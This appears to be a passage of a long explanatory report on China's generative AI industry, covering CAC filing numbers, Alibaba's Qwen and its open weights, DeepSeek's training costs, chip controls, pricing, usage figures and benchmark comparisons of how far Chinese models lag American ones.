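NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a newer test that covered false claims rather than refusals. It gave seven Chinese chatbots ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted. The chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). NewsGuard chose the claims because they favoured Beijing, so the figure does not measure how often these chatbots are wrong on other subjects.

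### Approval in 2026

The filing system that Baidu went through in 2023 now handles hundreds of services a year. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from 20 November, gives the latest official count. By the end of October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, 133 of them in the previous two months.

Another 955 products had completed a separate process called registration. A company that offers its own model files it with the national regulator. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model, for instance by sending users' questions to Ernie and displaying the answers, only has to register with its local CAC office. Both kinds of company must show users which model they are using and its filing or registration number.

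The table combines the November notice with earlier totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Total by | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

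The growth shows that approval is no longer rare, but not that it is easy, because the notice has no figure for companies that failed or gave up. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that the average filing there now took two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is still a noticeable delay in an industry where companies replace their models several times a year.

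Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and makes a separate generative AI filing with the provincial office. Foreign companies can also complete filings. Apple completed one in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

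China has added rules since Soo's report. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) notes that a separate measure now requires services to label AI-generated content. In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments announced rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a ban on giving users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules took effect in July, and the CAC's November notice lists one such service among the new filings.

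Enforcement continues after launch. According to Merits & Tree's July bulletin, the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The bulletin also reports that the National Development and Reform Commission wants to speed up work on a full AI law. The CAC still approves chatbots under the Interim Measures, more than three years after they took effect.

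## Alibaba, the other Chinese developers and the attempt to catch up

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value, a stock market record. Investors were reacting to R1, a language model from the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek that raised doubts about the amount American companies were spending on chips, according to Fortune (2025). Soo's survey of the other Chinese models appeared the next day.

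Soo began with DeepSeek's "claims" that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's models while using less advanced chips and less energy. After a passage on government policy, including a new AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), came entries on four companies:

- Alibaba: Qwen-2.5-1M, a series of open-source models for very long questions. Alibaba's models were mostly used by developers and by businesses such as banks and carmakers.
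- Baidu: Ernie Bot, with more than 300 million users.
- ByteDance: Doubao 1.5 Pro, which ByteDance said was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at coding, reasoning and Chinese. The Doubao chatbot had 60 million monthly users.
- Moonshot AI: Kimi k1.5, which the startup said matched or beat OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering.

### What the survey rested on

Soo marked the boldest comparisons as claims, writing "ByteDance says" and "Moonshot claims". The survey is good evidence of what the companies were claiming in January 2025, but it has no independent test results and quotes no outside expert, so it is very weak evidence of how good their models were.

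The Alibaba entry is less careful. Soo wrote, without attribution, that Qwen could "easily handle extremely long questions" and that its grasp of complex tasks was improving. Readers would take this as the AP's own finding, though nothing in the story suggests that the AP tested the model. The length is easy to check, since "1M" stands for the million tokens, or pieces of words, that the model can take in at once, but this figure doesn't show whether the model handles long questions "easily".

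The user numbers are also hard to compare. Doubao's 60 million is the number of people who used it in a month, while Ernie Bot's 300 million is probably everyone who had ever signed up. Soo called Doubao one of the most popular chatbots in China, even though its figure was a fifth of Ernie Bot's.

Soo's four entries left out Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, which Fortune (2025) included in a survey published the same day. They also left out Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which became one of China's strongest developers in 2026.

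The survey was out of date within a day, because Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year. Alibaba claimed that it surpassed DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. In *Alibaba launches new AI version 'better' than DeepSeek* (2025), Reuters took the unusual date as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on its rivals. The later version of Soo's survey, published that day, still listed the older Qwen model and not Qwen 2.5-Max.

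### The accusation against SenseTime

Soo had faced a harder problem with company claims in November 2023, when Grizzly Research accused SenseTime of inflating its revenue and SenseTime denied it. The AP headline called Grizzly a "research firm", but it is more exactly a short seller, which profits when the shares of the companies it criticises fall. SenseTime had an equally obvious reason to deny the accusation.

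Soo reported the accusation and the denial without choosing between them. That was right for a story written the same day, because checking a company's accounts takes far longer. SenseTime's shares regained about half of the day's losses by the close, but this is little evidence that the company was honest, since most investors knew no more about its accounts than Soo's readers did.

### Alibaba's route to open models

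Alibaba's chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, appeared without warning on 7 April 2023, when only corporate clients and a few media outlets could get an invitation, according to TechNode (2023). Alibaba formally presented it four days later. No AP report under Soo's byline has turned up on the launch, so the best record is the company's announcement.

Alibaba (2023) promised to put the model into all its businesses, starting with two products. In DingTalk, its office software, the model would summarise meetings, write emails and turn a photographed sketch into a small app. In Tmall Genie, its smart speaker, it would tell children stories and suggest recipes. Business customers could also adapt the model using their own data.

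Unlike Baidu, Alibaba did not compare its model with ChatGPT in the announcement. But like Baidu, it relied on a filmed demonstration, as DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival* (2023) noted, so outsiders could judge its model no better than Baidu's. China's state media were already worried about the rush and warned investors of a "valuation bubble", Gordon (2023) reported.

Version 2.0 followed on 31 October 2023, two weeks after Ernie 4.0, and this time the public could use it. Alibaba (2023) said the model had surpassed "some other prominent" language models on standard tests, but did not name them. This claim is even weaker than Baidu's claim to equal GPT-4, because Baidu at least named a rival that others could test.

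By then Alibaba had also begun releasing open models. In August 2023 it released Qwen-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat, which could answer questions about images, as Confino reported in *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race* (2023). Two years later Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said the company had released open Qwen models of every size and type, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

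Giving away an expensive model makes more sense for Alibaba than for most companies because it also rents out computers, and developers who download Qwen for free still need somewhere to run it. In October 2023, Alibaba said that half of China's large-model companies ran on its cloud.

Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025, including those of Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It still releases other models openly, but customers can use the top ones only through Alibaba.

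Alibaba was much slower to win over ordinary users. Its app had 3.06 million monthly users in September 2025, compared with 172 million for Doubao and 145 million for DeepSeek, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China’s Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025). Soo's description of Alibaba's models as mainly a tool for developers and businesses therefore remained accurate for most of 2025.

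### What open weights allow

Soo called Qwen "open-source", as most news reports do. "Open-weight" is more exact, because anyone can download the model's parameters (weights), but the developer usually keeps the training data secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed the training data for R1 either.

A company with a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, keep its data there, and train the model further for its own purposes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how many Chinese developers first built on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, before their own models became good enough for others to build on.

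The success of open models put pressure on competitors to open theirs too. Baidu's Robin Li had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, but Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Licences also became looser. Alibaba restricted the use of some Qwen 2.5 models in 2024, then released Qwen3 under terms that allow almost any use.

### The six-million-dollar model

Soo's survey gave no price for training R1, but most coverage put it at about $6 million, often compared with $100 million for GPT-4. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. In September 2025 it reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million.

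These figures cover very little beyond the final training, so $6 million would not have been enough to develop R1 from scratch. DeepSeek said that the V3 figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, and neither figure includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been collecting thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

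Still, the research group Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a fifth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ or so that GPT-4 took. R1 also did much better on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring 139 to GPT-4's 126. But this comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's own contribution, because GPT-4 was nearly two years old when R1 came out, and developers in general had since learned to train models more efficiently.

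Epoch's index also supports the claim that R1 was on a par with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, scored 141, and its margin of error overlaps with R1's.

Part of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. The model consists of many smaller networks, the "experts", and a component that picks a few of them for each token. One Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so each token takes much less calculation than in an ordinary model of the same size. The French company Mistral had already used the design, but Meinhardt and colleagues judge DeepSeek's version particularly effective.

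R1 was also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. "It's just thinking out loud, basically," Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's o1 already did the same. Writing out these steps improves answers to hard questions, but every extra token uses computing power. A model that is cheap to train can therefore still use a lot of energy when answering questions, which is a reason to be cautious about the energy claim Soo reported.

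### Working under chip controls

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia made the H800, a version of one of its chips, for China to comply with those limits. The H800s that DeepSeek used were therefore "less advanced", as Soo wrote, but not primitive. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

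Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that Chinese companies now use domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, rent data centres abroad, or buy American hardware on the grey market. In April 2026, Alibaba unveiled a data centre that runs entirely on chips of its own design. But Chinese chips remain well behind in performance, and factories still produce too many faulty ones. The chips also use several incompatible software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each, as Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily.

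Chip controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economise, and the popularity of mixture-of-experts models is consistent with that. This doesn't show that the controls backfired, because an efficient developer could train an even better model with more chips. Chinese developers are also short of money. Alibaba spent about $17 billion on capital investment in 2025, while Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $94 billion.

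The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a less flattering explanation for China's progress. It found that much of it rests on capabilities "extracted from American models" through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of a newer Z.ai model, puts more weight on how fast Chinese companies release their work. The two explanations can both be true, and distillation is hard to measure from outside because a model trained this way may not show where it learned its answers.

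### Low prices

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs between a fifth and a seventh as much per output token as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, The Next Web (2026) reported. This comparison overstates its price advantage, because those models are stronger and American companies also sell weaker models cheaply.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made a fairer comparison. It compared the full cost of tasks solved by both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This was an improvement on September 2025, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance.

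It is unclear how long the low prices will last. Gordon reports that Zhipu took in 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were raising prices by April 2026.

### Who uses Chinese models

Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads there and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) cites a later Hugging Face report that puts the Chinese share at about 41%. Some of the difference may be growth, but the two figures may also count different things.

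Downloads are a poor measure of use because a company can serve millions of customers with a model it downloaded once, while a hobbyist can download ten models and never use them. Some companies also don't disclose which models they use. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after users noticed, Gordon reported.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among models from many companies, gives a more direct measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model there in the 30 days to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens. That is under 3 trillion a day, while China's data regulator said in March that the country was processing 140 trillion a day. OpenRouter is therefore a small part of the market, and it probably attracts developers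 who shop around for low prices. The ranking shows that Chinese models are popular with those developers, but it doesn't show that most people prefer them.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind. China had therefore not overtaken the United States in January 2025, when Soo reported a fear that it might have.

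Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 seem to differ widely. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Its estimate fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. CAISI, however, judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

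CAISI's scores help to explain why. The table comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | 96.4% | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4% | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 78.0% |

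All three models score nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test no longer shows a difference between them, and an average that includes many such tests makes any gap look small. The American model is far ahead on PortBench, which is harder. CAISI has never published PortBench's questions, so no developer could have trained a model on them.

CAISI combines the test results using a method borrowed from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). On the resulting scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

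For difficult work, the gap in months is better evidence than the percentages, because CAISI's tests include hard ones such as PortBench. CAISI is part of the US government and has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw the scores. Huxiu's Chinese analysis similarly found in June that Chinese models had nearly caught up in everyday conversation in Chinese but were much less reliable in long programming tasks.

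Soo was careful to attribute companies' claims to them, and the same caution is still needed. DeepSeek's own test results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated about eight. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

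The gap may have narrowed since July, because both Z.ai and DeepSeek have released newer models. An AP story carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported that China was closing the gap in September. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often wait months. If that is right, the best unreleased American models are further ahead of China's than the published figures show.
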